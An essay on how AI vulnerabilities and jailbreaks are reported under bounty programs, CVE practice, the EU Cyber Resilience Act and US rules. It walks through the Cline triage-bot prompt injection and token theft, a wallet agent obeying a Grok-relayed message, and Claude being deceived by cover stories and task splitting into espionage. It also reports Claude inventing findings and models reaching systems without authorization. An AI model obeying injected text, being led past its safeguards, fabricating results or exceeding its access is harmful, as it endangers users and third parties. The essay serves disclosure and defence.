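Most bounty programs exclude jailbreaks. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) quotes Google's reasons, which are that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. Microsoft gave Russell the first reason. It is weaker for jailbreaks than for Russell's findings, because weapon instructions put people outside the session at risk.

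OpenAI's safety program excludes ordinary jailbreaks, including those that produce rude language or information anyone can find with a search engine. OpenAI pays for some dangerous jailbreaks through separate campaigns. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that made the model answer all five of its biological safety questions in a new chat without triggering moderation. Researchers had to apply between April 23 and June 22, so anyone who had not applied and found such a jailbreak later would have had to report it another way.

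Anthropic has been more welcoming. In policies that Piao and colleagues collected up to August 2025, it actively sought reports about its models' safety and had expanded its bounty program to include attacks on its safeguards. It now also has a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks.

Microsoft accepts reports of harmful output but pays no Copilot bounty for them. Researchers submit these reports through the same portal as vulnerabilities and select "AI derived harm". Microsoft then decides only whether the issue is in scope for investigation, without rating its severity. It considers how detailed the answer was and whether the information was already available. The harm categories range from offensive language to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For the weapons category, the answer must contain information that is not readily public.

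The lack of a rating is a little odd, because Microsoft (2024) had explained that the severity of a jailbreak depends on which guardrail it gets past. Microsoft presumably treats a report about weapons as more urgent than one about swearing, but an outsider can't tell without a rating.

### What 264 companies accept

Piao and colleagues provide the best evidence on the wider industry. They selected 264 companies with substantial AI products from lists by the market analyst Gartner, leaving out companies that only put a chatbot on their website. They then searched for each company's disclosure policy, which tells outsiders how to report a flaw and what the company will accept.

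Of the 264 companies, 96 (36%) had no public channel for reporting flaws, not even a security email address. Some may have had one that the researchers couldn't find, but anyone with a flaw to report would probably have had the same trouble. Only 48 companies mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies, which is 18% of all the companies and 29% of the 168 with a channel.

The figures for particular attacks have much smaller denominators:

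| Subject | Mentions in policies | In scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Jailbreaks | 11 | 3 | 27% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 | 45% |
| Hallucinations (false statements by a model) | 7 | 1 | 14% |

So the finding that 71% of policies accept prompt injection rests on ten companies, fewer than 4% of the sample. If one of them changed its mind, the share would fall by seven percentage points. (The paper also gives 17% for hallucinations in one place, but its own counts make 14%.)

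A company may accept a report of prompt injection even if its policy doesn't mention it. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, fixed a flaw that let a prompt injection run any code, although its policy didn't mention AI vulnerabilities. Only seven companies with a reporting channel refused reports of AI vulnerabilities outright.

The wording of a policy seems to affect whether an AI flaw is in scope. When companies described flaws by their effect, such as unauthorized access to data, the flaws were in scope 91% of the time. Companies were much less likely to accept flaws they called jailbreaks. This is roughly what one would expect if most vendors, like Microsoft, ask what the attacker gained. A researcher is therefore better off reporting that a customer's files leaked than that the model disobeyed its instructions, even when both are true.

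Among companies that excluded AI problems, eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven cited expected model behavior, and five said the problem could not be reproduced reliably. Two said they couldn't patch it. That is the weakest reason for refusing a report, because a company can limit what an assistant can access even when it can't fix the model.

The policies also leave out much of the harm that reaches the news. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the reported incidents that Piao and colleagues linked to these companies, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports of such problems. The incident data come largely from the media and probably overstate misinformation, which is designed to attract attention, but that bias is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The policy data stop in August 2025, before Google's new program and OpenAI's safety bounty,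 so coverage may have improved since.

### Who assigns a CVE

When a vendor accepts a researcher's report, the researcher can expect money, and the flaw may also get a CVE identifier and a public record. Several hundred organizations, called CVE Numbering Authorities, can assign these identifiers. Many of them, including Microsoft, are software vendors that assign identifiers for their own products.

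A researcher normally begins by reporting the problem privately to the vendor, which tries to reproduce it and decides whether it is a vulnerability. If it is, the vendor reserves a CVE identifier, usually prepares a fix, and publishes a record with a short description and the affected product. If it isn't, the vendor assigns no CVE. The researcher can then appeal to a higher authority in the CVE program, which may assign one despite the vendor's objection. The record can carry a note that the vendor disputes it.

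The vendor therefore makes the first decision on whether a finding in its own product is a vulnerability. It has an interest in the answer, but it also knows the product best, especially when the product is an online service such as Copilot. An outside authority can't inspect Copilot's inner workings, so an appeal would have to rely largely on what Microsoft was willing to explain.

Without a CVE, a finding has no common identifier. Security teams that follow public vulnerability lists won't see it, and they have no official severity score to help them decide how urgently to respond. Researchers who find the same behavior a year later may not know it was already reported. Customers have no easy way to learn whether the vendor quietly fixed it. When a vendor repairs a service on its own servers, as Microsoft did after EchoLeak, the CVE record is most of the information customers get about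 the flaw.

The lack of a CVE doesn't cancel any legal duty. Under the GDPR, a company that loses personal data must still assess and report the breach. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability by what an attacker could do with it, not by whether it has a CVE. A vendor that rejected a finding under its own bug bar would have to reassess it if criminals began to use it, but it would be starting late, and its customers would have no public record to help them recognize the attack.

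Some findings also get a public record through CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of flaws and publishes its own numbered vulnerability notes. In one note, CERT/CC describes two jailbreaks, the first of which worked on products from eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. It calls them low in severity on their own. No single vendor was in a position to test and describe its competitors' products as that note does.

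### FLARE-AI and the risk of flooding vendors

Longpre and colleagues propose that researchers should not have to decide whether they have found a vulnerability. Their reporting system, FLARE-AI, accepts any flaw, which they define as conditions or behaviors that allow someone to violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. The policy may be explicit or implied, and the flaw need not have a victim. Most jailbreaks would qualify, and Russell's way around the upload filter clearly would, because Copilot had a rule against those files.

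The team compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC. Many AI researchers didn't know some of the reporting channels existed. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. The forms ranged from seven fields for OpenAI's security bounty to 53 for MITRE ATLAS, a collection of attacks on AI systems, and it was hard to match one form's categories of flaws to another's. Someone with a jailbreak that worked on eight companies' models would have had to fill in a different form for nearly every company.

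In FLARE-AI, the reporter first classifies the problem, and the answers determine which questions appear next. Six of the 17 to 30 fields are compulsory. The system then produces a report in a standard format that other software can read. The reporter can download the report or have the system send it to several developers, coordinators and incident databases at once.

Microsoft's guidance for Copilot also covers sexual images of children. Only one of the 12 other systems had guidance on this. In many countries, possessing such an image is a crime whatever the reason, so a researcher who saved one as evidence could be breaking the law. Microsoft's security team doesn't accept reports of these images and directs people to other channels.

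A system that accepts more kinds of problem and sends each report to eight companies could overwhelm vendors with reports. Microsoft (2026) already processes thousands of vulnerability reports a year. ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026) reports that AI tools have led to a surge in submissions at Google, many of them poor or describing something no attacker could exploit. Google responded by rewarding quality and real-world impact over volume. Researchers pointed out to SecurityWeek that some rewards for flaws in its Chrome browser are now a tenth of what they were. Accepting more kinds of problem would also take away a vendor's quickest reason for closing a case, which is that the finding is not a vulnerability.

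FLARE-AI's design partly addresses this concern. Reports arrive already classified, so a vendor could automatically send reports of data leaks to its security team and reports of jailbreaks to its safety team. Reports should also contain details that developers told Longpre and colleagues they often lack, such as the model version and whether the reporter used the model through a website or another company's product. A common format would make duplicates easier to spot. Vendors also don't have to pay for a flaw report or call the flaw a vulnerability.

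This would make good reports easier to handle but do little about bad ones, because an AI tool can fill in six fields in seconds and somebody still has to check whether the flaw is real. Proof that the attack works would help more than a better form. Microsoft asks Copilot researchers for the identifier of the conversation in which the problem occurred, so its staff can look at what happened. Reports in a shared system could include something similar wherever a vendor provides it, and vendors could review reports without it last.

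## Cline and the duty to report exploited flaws

Cline is an open-source coding assistant that programmers install in their code editor or run from the command line. On February 17, 2026, an intruder published an unauthorized version of the command-line tool, using a credential that had probably leaked through a prompt injection. For about eight hours, anyone who installed the tool got that version. Unlike EchoLeak, Cline's flaw seems to have been exploited by a real attacker.

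No personal data is known to have leaked, so the GDPR would have had little bearing on the incident. But the reporting duty in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which has since begun to apply, doesn't depend on whether personal data is involved.

### From a triage bot to an unauthorized release

Cline keeps its code in a public GitHub repository, where users can open issues, such as bug reports. On December 21, 2025, its developers added a bot, built on Anthropic's Claude, to do an initial review of new issues. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the bot could run commands, and any GitHub user could trigger it by opening an issue. Instructions hidden in an issue's title could therefore make the bot run an attacker's code. The bot had few permissions of its own, but it shared storage with the process that built Cline's nightly test versions, and that process could access the credentials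 for publishing Cline's software.

The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw in late December and reported it on January 1 through GitHub's private channel and by email. In *Clinejection*, written under the name adnanthekhan, Khan lists three more attempts to reach Cline. The last, on February 7, produced only a ticket number. Khan disclosed the flaw publicly on February 9. Cline removed the bot within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials.

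The next day, an anonymous person emailed Khan claiming to have working Cline credentials, and Khan passed this on to Cline. Cline replied on February 11 that it had revoked all the old credentials and had checked every release since December 21 without finding an unauthorized one. But its staff had deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry that distributes the command-line tool, and the exposed one still worked. They had some reason to think they had revoked everything, because they had checked npm's management page and it showed no active tokens.

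At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0. The only change from the previous version was that it also installed OpenClaw, a separate open-source AI agent. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m., marked the bad one as deprecated seven minutes later and revoked the right token. GitLab's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) reproduces Cline's security advisory, which gives the same account of the release. Cline states on its website that the versions that run inside code editors were never affected.

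The usual figure for the damage, about 4,000 downloads, comes from the security firm StepSecurity rather than Cline, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. It is plausible, because another firm, Socket, put the tool's normal traffic at around 90,000 downloads a week, or about 4,300 in eight hours (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1680*). LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays a blog post that counts each download as a separate machine. This probably overstates the number of machines, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly.

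Nobody disputes the flaw or the unauthorized release, but no one has publicly shown that the intruder got the token through the bot, the step that makes this a prompt injection case. Khan found suspicious failures in Cline's nightly builds between January 31 and February 3 that looked like traces of an attack tool Khan had published. Khan calls the bot "the most obvious path" but says it is unclear whether the intruder took it. Cline's postmortem explains what an attacker could have done with the flaw, and the AI Incident Database says the intruder "reportedly" exploited it.

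The inference is still good because the traces appeared in the process that the flaw exposed, while the flaw was open, and someone claimed to have the credentials a week before they turned out to work. Documented injections in the wild are so rare that this is one of the better cases.

### What a manufacturer has to report

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for "products with digital elements", a term that covers most hardware and software that connects to a device or network. Most of the rules start on December 11, 2027, but the reporting duty has applied since September 11, 2026, including to products already on the market.

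The duty falls on the manufacturer. Under the definitions reproduced in cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Cyber Resilience Act*, this is the person or company that develops a product, or has someone else develop it, and markets it under its own name or trademark, whether or not customers pay. A bank that only uses a coding assistant internally is not the assistant's manufacturer and has nothing to report under this law, even if an attacker attacks the bank through it.

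A manufacturer must report two kinds of event. One is an actively exploited vulnerability in its product. The Act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" of a product that a cyber threat can exploit. It counts as actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it in a system without the system owner's permission. Flaws that researchers find through good-faith testing are exempt, according to recital 68, one of the Act's opening explanatory passages. Khan's test on a copy of Cline's repository would therefore not have triggered the duty.

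The other is a severe incident that affects the product's security. Recital 68 describes this as an attack on the manufacturer's development, production or maintenance processes that could put users at greater risk, and gives the example of an attacker who gets malicious code into the channel for security updates. Under Article 14, such an incident is severe if it meets either of these tests:

- It harms, or could harm, the product's ability to protect sensitive or important data or functions.
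- It has led, or could lead, to malicious code getting into the product or running on a user's systems.

The deadlines differ only at the end:

| Report | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after becoming aware | 24 hours after becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | 72 hours after becoming aware | 72 hours after becoming aware |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or mitigation is available | One month after the fuller notification |

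The 14-day deadline for the final report suits prompt injection poorly, because vendors can rarely fix it completely. Blocking the route that the attacker used should be enough to start the 14 days, because the Act accepts a "corrective or mitigating measure". If the vendor finds no mitigation, the 14 days never start, although the authorities can ask for an interim report.

The manufacturer files each report once, on a platform run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. The report goes to ENISA and to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), which normally passes it to its counterparts in other countries where the product is available. The manufacturer must also tell the affected users, and sometimes all users, what happened and what they can do about it. If the manufacturer is slow to tell them, the CSIRT may do so.

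On July 27, 2026, the European Commission published guidance on the Act. It isn't binding, but Jones Day expects the authorities that enforce the Act to refer to it (*EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). The guidance follows the data protection authorities in treating a manufacturer as aware of something once it is reasonably certain of it (Orrick, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026).

### Whether Cline would have had to report

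Cline owed no report under this law, because everything happened months before the duty began. But suppose it had already applied in February 2026.

Cline would first have had to determine whether it was a manufacturer under the Act. Its tool is software that people install, which the Act can cover, but the tool is also open source, and the Act covers open-source software only when someone supplies it commercially. According to Orrick's summary of the guidance, supply is commercial if the supplier charges for the software, gives it away to make money from other products or services, or requires users to hand over personal data for purposes other than security or compatibility. Selling optional support separately is not enough to make the supply commercial.

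A free "community version" of a paid product doesn't count as being on the market either, even if its code is almost the same. A company that offers both is the manufacturer of the paid version but only a "steward" of the free one, with lighter obligations. Stewards have no reporting duty until December 11, 2027, according to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

So if Cline earned money by selling services through the free tool, it would have had to consider reporting within a day. If it sold a separate edition and gave this one away, it might have had no duty to report, although the same 4,000 downloads would have installed the same unwanted agent. Users would seem to have the same interest in a warning either way, but lawmakers probably didn't want to burden volunteers and foundations, and had to set the limit somewhere. For the rest of the example, we assume Cline was a manufacturer.

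The prompt injection would probably not have been reportable as an exploited vulnerability, even though many people would call it the actual flaw in the case. The duty covers flaws "contained in the product", and this one was in a bot that did administrative work for Cline and was not included when people installed the product. The guidance confirms that a manufacturer's internal build and release systems are not part of its product.

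The case would have been different if the planted text had worked on the tool instead. Suppose a programmer asks Cline to explain a project downloaded from the internet, and a comment in the code makes Cline send the programmer's passwords to a stranger. That flaw would be in the product, so the company would have to report it as an actively exploited vulnerability once it had reliable evidence that a malicious person had used it against someone.

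The theft of the token fits the definition of a severe incident much better. It let an outsider publish software under Cline's name, which is close to the Act's example of an attack on the update channel.

Cline could have objected that OpenClaw is a legitimate program and that it "delivered" no malicious code, but the objection would have failed because the test also covers incidents that are "capable of leading" to malicious code. Whoever held the token could have published anything. On that reading, the incident was already severe when the intruder stole the token, and the release on February 17 only made the severity obvious. The objection is also open to dispute on the facts. OSV's *Malicious code in cline (npm)* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, lists the release as malicious, and installing an AI agent with broad access to a computer without asking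 is not harmless.

### When Cline's 24 hours would have started

Khan's report of January 1 described a flaw that, as far as anyone knew, no one had exploited, so it would not have started any reporting deadline even if Cline had read it. This limits what the reporting duty can achieve, because the most useful thing Cline could have done was answer the report in January, and the Act's rules on handling vulnerability reports don't apply until December 2027.

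February 9 is a harder case. Khan's article drew attention to the suspicious nightly builds, and the anonymous email claiming to have valid credentials arrived the next day. Such an email is weak evidence by itself, because people make these claims to show off or to get money. Together with the traces in the builds, though, it gave Cline good reason to investigate urgently. Cline did investigate and found no unauthorized releases, but that check could not reveal a stolen token that nobody had used yet.

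An authority could reasonably conclude that Cline became aware around February 10 or 11, if Cline's logs showed that an intruder had reached the process holding the credentials. It could also conclude that Cline had only a suspicion until February 17. Cline apologized to Khan for treating the credential replacement as complete, and a regulator might have judged that mistake more harshly than the late report.

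By the morning of February 17 there was no doubt left. StepSecurity's monitoring had flagged the release at 3:40 a.m. Pacific, 14 minutes after it appeared. Cline must have known by 11:23 a.m., when it published the replacement. Taking that as the latest possible time, it would have had to do the following:

- By 11:23 a.m. on February 18, send an early warning that said whether it suspected a malicious act and, where it knew, which EU countries the tool was available in.
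- By 11:23 a.m. on February 20, send an initial assessment, with the steps it had taken and the steps users could take.
- By March 20 at the latest, send a final report on the severity and impact, the likely cause and the measures taken.

None of this would have been very hard, since Cline's public advisory already contained most of what the 72-hour notification requires. The final report must give the root cause that is "likely" to have triggered the incident, so Cline could have named the prompt injection without proving it was the cause. Naming the cause may be the most valuable part of the process, because a CSIRT that received several such reports would learn that attackers were targeting triage bots, and other companies could then check for such attacks.

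Choosing the CSIRT might have taken longer. A manufacturer based in the EU reports in the country where it mainly makes its security decisions. One with no establishment in the EU reports in the country of its authorized representative or, failing that, of its main importer, then of its main distributor, and finally in the country with the most users. The maker of a free download may well have no representative, importer or distributor in the EU, and would then have to work out which country has the most users. ENISA warns that a CSIRT may invalidate a report that should have gone to another country, in which case the manufacturer has to file it again.

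Researchers, like anyone else, may voluntarily report a flaw or an incident to a CSIRT. If an outsider reports one that the manufacturer would have to report, the CSIRT must inform the manufacturer without undue delay. Khan tried for more than five weeks to reach Cline without success, and a call from a government team might have worked better. ENISA's platform doesn't take voluntary reports yet, so researchers have to contact a CSIRT directly.

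### The Grok wallet transfer

In another case, the attacker took money but no personal data. An AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet acted on a message relayed by Grok, xAI's chatbot, and made a transfer it should not have made.

The wallet agent treated text that had passed through another AI system as an order from the wallet's owner. The GDPR does not cover this, because a payment is not a personal data breach. The Cyber Resilience Act fits better because it also protects a product's functions, and sending money is one of a wallet's most important functions. If an attacker deliberately exploited the agent's trust in such messages, the agent's maker would seem to have an actively exploited vulnerability in its product, since the wallet's owner had not given permission.

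Grok's part is less clear. It passed on a message, as chatbots ordinarily do, and the wallet agent was built to treat that message as a payment order. The agent's maker would therefore be the more natural one to report the flaw. But this assumes that the agent is a product. If it runs only as an online service, the Act may not cover it.

### Assistants that run only online

Under the guidance, whether software is covered depends on where it runs. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard cites the Commission's example that an app installed on a phone is a product, while a web application used only through a browser is not, unless it supports another product's functions. Browser extensions are covered because they run on the user's device.

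The European Commission's March 2026 draft, *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), referred to making software available "for download or remote access", which might have suggested that remote use was enough. The final guidance treats software as a service when it runs elsewhere and the user merely accesses it.

A chatbot that exists only as a website is therefore outside the Act. If the same company also offers a phone app, the app is a product, and so are the company's servers to the extent that the app can't work without them, which the Act calls remote data processing. If an attacker used one injection against both the website and the app, running on the same servers and model, the company would have to report it because of the app. Most large AI companies offer an app, so the exemption is narrower than it sounds. EchoLeak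 would probably have come under the Act if a criminal had used it after September 2026, since Copilot also works inside installed versions of Outlook and Teams.

The division works less well when two companies are involved. Suppose a small firm sells an email app that sends each message to another company's model for a summary, and an attacker plants an instruction that makes the app forward private mail. The model is not part of the firm's remote data processing, because someone else designed and runs it. If the model's developer offers it only over the internet, the developer has supplied a service, not a product. But the app let a summary trigger an outgoing email, which is a weakness in the app even if the model is also flawed, so the firm should report it.

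However, the model's developer may know more than the firm. The firm might know of one attack, while the developer could see the same pattern in 50 customers' apps. The developer would have no duty under this Act to tell anybody, though it might have one under NIS2 if the incident was significant.

The Act may not cover every model that customers download and run themselves. It defines software as computer code, and a model's weights are a very large set of numbers. A company that sells the weights together with a program to run them has presumably sold a product. It is less clear whether weights published alone count as one. The Commission has said it may issue further guidance on how the Act relates to the EU AI Act, which would be a sensible place to settle this.

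### Jailbreaks and the system owner's permission

The attacker in a jailbreak is normally the user, so whether a jailbreak can count as active exploitation depends largely on the phrase "without permission of the system owner". The Act does not define "system owner" or "malicious actor".

The answer is easiest when the user owns the whole system. Someone who jailbreaks a model on their own laptop has given permission as the owner, so this isn't exploitation under the Act, however dangerous the output. The answer is also easy when the user and the owner are plainly different people. If an employee jailbreaks a company's assistant to read colleagues' salaries, the company owns the system and has not agreed to this. The employee is acting maliciously, and this is a security breach in the ordinary sense.

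Most jailbreaks fall in between. For example, a person installs a chatbot's app and uses a jailbreak to get instructions for a weapon. The phone belongs to the user, but the model runs on the developer's servers, and the developer's terms forbid this. If the relevant system is the servers, the user acted without permission. Recital 68 partly supports this reading because it refers to "the system owner and its users" as different parties, which fits a company that runs a service for the public.

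The case against it comes from the same recital, which describes active exploitation as a "security breach" that results from someone making use of a flaw. A jailbreak that only produces forbidden text is hard to call a security breach, for the same reasons that it fits NIS2's definition of an incident poorly. Recital 51 provides weak additional support. Under that recital, makers of high-risk AI systems should consider attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter how the system behaves, and a customer with an account is not obviously a third party.

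A jailbreak is probably reportable under the Act when it gives someone access to data or functions that belong to someone else, but not when it only produces forbidden text. On a broader reading, even trivial jailbreaks would count. This is an interpretation that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle, and neither Orrick's nor Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the Commission's guidance mentions jailbreaks.

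Even on the broader reading, a developer would have to know that the user was malicious. The developer could tell from the logs that the safeguard failed, but often not why the user wanted it to fail, because a novelist, a bored teenager and a terrorist may all type much the same thing.

Under the broader reading, a developer would report a jailbreak technique only once, however many people used it, because ENISA asks for one notification per exploited vulnerability. Reporting would still be a lot of work for a developer that discovers new techniques every week, since someone has to enter each notification by hand. A developer that isn't sure whether a jailbreak qualifies can't yet report it voluntarily through the platform, so it has to file it as a mandatory report or write to the CSIRT directly.

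## A jailbroken Claude used for espionage

In September 2025 Anthropic found people using its model Claude to break into other organizations' computers. Developers often can't tell why someone wants to get past their safeguards, but in this case Anthropic could. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labels GTG-1002.

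For reporting purposes, the failure of Claude's safeguards in Anthropic's own service was a separate event from the intrusions into several organizations' networks. Those organizations had no part in the jailbreak and may never have used Claude. Anthropic knew far more than anyone else about the jailbreak, but most of the legal duties fell on the victims.

### How the operators used Claude

The group targeted roughly 30 organizations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions but did not name the victims.

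The operators built an attack system around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and connected it to ordinary security-testing tools. A person chose a target. Claude then mapped the target's network, looked for flaws, exploited them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. At one technology company, it searched databases for proprietary information and ranked what it found by intelligence value. People made the main decisions, such as when to move from reconnaissance to breaking in and which data to take.

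Anthropic estimates from the speed and volume of the requests that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, but it doesn't say what it counted. In its two worked examples, Claude works for one to six hours and the operator for 2 to 20 minutes, so Claude's share of the time would be nearer 95%. It is also unclear whether the estimate includes building the attack system. The figure is probably best read as a rough statement that people supervised and Claude did most of the rest.

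Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with attacks, so the operators had to deceive it. They claimed to work for cybersecurity firms that were testing defenses. They also divided each attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own, and Claude carried them out without seeing how they fit together.

Unlike a jailbreak that gets a chatbot to give weapon instructions, this one drew many individual responses from Claude that would have been acceptable in another setting, since security testers make similar requests every day with their clients' permission. The harm came from the operation's purpose, which a safety classifier that checks one response at a time would have trouble detecting. Anthropic noticed the operation only because the activity went on for so long.

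It is therefore hard to say when the safeguards failed. It could have been when Claude accepted the cover story, when it first probed a network without the owner's permission, or when it first broke into one. The only date Anthropic gives is mid-September, when it detected the operation. A law that required developers to report such failures would probably have to measure any reporting deadline from detection.

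### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Nearly everything known about the campaign comes from Anthropic. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of how attackers operate, has an entry on the campaign that closely follows Anthropic's account. The entry is more cautious about the group's origin, describing it as having a "likely China nexus".

Outside researchers complained that they couldn't check Anthropic's account. Martin Zugec of the security firm Bitdefender told the BBC that the report made bold claims without verifiable evidence. Anthropic published no technical indicators, such as the internet addresses the attackers used, which other organizations could have compared with their own logs. It also didn't explain how it had traced the group to the Chinese state.

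This criticism is fair. Some indicators would have been of little use because the attackers relied mostly on open-source tools that thousands of other people use, but addresses and account details could have helped. Anthropic says it gave information to authorities and industry partners, so some people outside the company may have been able to check its claims, but they haven't published their conclusions.

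Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group had a different objection. He asked in comments to Ars Technica why models would do what these attackers wanted 90% of the time when everyone else had to put up with flattery, refusals and nonsense. Anthropic's report partly answers this. The cover story explains why Claude refused so little, and the report admits that Claude overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, claiming to have credentials that didn't work and presenting public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

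Anthropic also corrected its announcement. The company first reported that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. A day later, it changed this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

The report ends by urging security teams to use AI for defense, a service Anthropic sells, so the company had some interest in telling a dramatic story. But it also had to admit that its safeguards had failed against a hostile state's hackers, which makes the basic account more credible. The claimed autonomy is easier to believe now than in 2025. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations, after a mistake left the test environment connected to the internet (Markovic, 2026, *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent*).

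For the victims' reporting duties, Claude's exact share of the work hardly matters, because those duties depend on what the group took.

### What Anthropic had to report and what it chose to

Anthropic probably suffered no security incident in the ordinary sense in September 2025. The operators used accounts on its service, and nothing suggests that they broke into its systems or took its data. No US federal law required an AI developer to report a jailbreak, and California's law on critical safety incidents took effect only in January 2026. The EU AI Act already required developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but the theft of secrets doesn't clearly count as one.

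Anthropic nevertheless acted quickly. It investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organizations "as appropriate" and worked with authorities. It published its report about two months after detecting the operation. It also improved its cyberattack classifiers and began work on detecting autonomous attacks earlier.

The words "as appropriate" leave it unclear whether Anthropic contacted all 30 targets. It may have seen little reason to warn organizations the group had failed to break into. But Anthropic could see only what the attackers did with Claude, so it could not rule out that they had got into those organizations some other way.

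For the organizations that were breached, the private warning mattered much more than the public report. Anthropic found evidence that the group had passed its access to other teams for longer operations. Banning the Claude accounts would not have removed those teams from a victim's network. The victim had to remove them itself, which it could do only once it knew about the intrusion.

Anthropic could also have told victims what they had lost. The attackers fed large amounts of stolen material to Claude for analysis, so the company's records might show which files interested the group, even if a victim's own logs were missing. But Anthropic might not know whether a stolen document was trivial or valuable.

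Anthropic has continued to report misuse. Malpedia, a library of research on malicious software, indexes a September 2026 report by Anthropic under 37 labels like GTG-1002. That is a good deal of voluntary disclosure, but the company still decides which cases to include, when to publish and how much to say, and outsiders cannot tell what it has left out.

The reporting duty in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act might not have changed much, even if it had already applied. The Act could cover Claude Code because it is a program that people install. But the attackers reached the victims' data through flaws in the victims' systems, and the jailbreak only gave them a capable assistant. If one of those flaws was in a commercial product, the product's maker would have had a clearer duty to report than Anthropic.

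### The victims' duties in the United States

Anthropic didn't say which countries the victims were in. A US victim's duties would have depended on what kind of organization it was.

At the time, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required US public companies to disclose a material cybersecurity incident in a public filing, Form 8-K, within four business days of deciding that it was material. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Companies couldn't unreasonably delay deciding whether an incident was material. The filing had to describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its likely impact on the company. The US Attorney General could authorize a delay in filing if disclosure would endanger national security or public safety, which could well be the case with state espionage.

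The second law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), is not yet in operation. It will require organizations in sectors such as energy, finance and chemicals to report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing that a qualifying incident has occurred, and within 24 hours of paying a ransom (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*).

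These duties begin only once CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and missed its October 2025 deadline for finishing it. The final version went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and was still pending on November 10. Companies could argue for changes even during the review, as the law firm Wiley pointed out in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*.

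The proposal would have covered an estimated 316,244 organizations in 16 sectors, according to PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure*. Many commenters wanted a narrower scope and closer alignment with other federal reporting rules.

The text under review isn't public, so nobody outside the government can yet check whether it mentions AI. It may not need to, because CIRCIA, like the EU laws, defines reportable incidents mainly by their effects, such as a substantial loss of confidentiality.

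Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. Other organizations may report voluntarily, and a federal program can protect what they submit from public disclosure.

Suppose GTG-1002 broke into a publicly traded US chemical manufacturer. On Monday, September 22, 2025, Anthropic calls to warn the company. By noon on Wednesday, the company's staff have established that an intruder copied secret formulas. Managers spend the next week working out what the formulas would be worth to a competitor, and on Thursday, October 2, they decide that the theft is material. The company has until Wednesday, October 8, to file with the SEC.

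If CIRCIA's rule had already applied to the company, its report to CISA would have been due by noon on Saturday, September 27, well before the managers had decided anything about investors. If they had concluded that the formulas were outdated and worth little, the company would not have had to file with the SEC but might still have had to report to CISA.

The actual rules in 2025 were less demanding. If the manufacturer had been privately owned and the intruder had taken no personal data, the company might well have had no duty to tell anyone, unless a contract or a sector regulator required it.

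### The AI agent breach reported in Spain

A year later, on September 14, 2026, Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, announced that a victim had notified it of a personal data breach in which an AI agent had reportedly carried out the attack. It was the first such notification the agency had received.

According to the AEPD's *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque*, by its deputy director, Francisco Pérez Bes, the agent searched generic files for vulnerabilities and logged in. It then looked for flaws in the application on its own and found one that let it change personal data and view invoices. Under the GDPR, this was a breach of the data's integrity as well as its confidentiality.

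Pérez Bes cautioned that the information came from the affected organization, that the agency still had to analyze it, and that a single notification couldn't establish a trend. The attacker's use of a particular model also didn't mean that the model or its provider's infrastructure had been compromised, or that the tool had been designed for malicious use. The agency referred to a well-known language model without naming it.

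*AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack* (Muncaster, 2026) reports an argument by Simon Phillips, chief technology officer of the security firm CybaVerse, that the case implies someone jailbroke an advanced model or otherwise got around its guardrails. Nobody has established that this happened.

That guess is reasonable, but there are other explanations. The attacker may have used a downloadable model with weak or no safeguards, since some of those are well known too. Or the requests may have looked like routine security testing, which a provider might allow.

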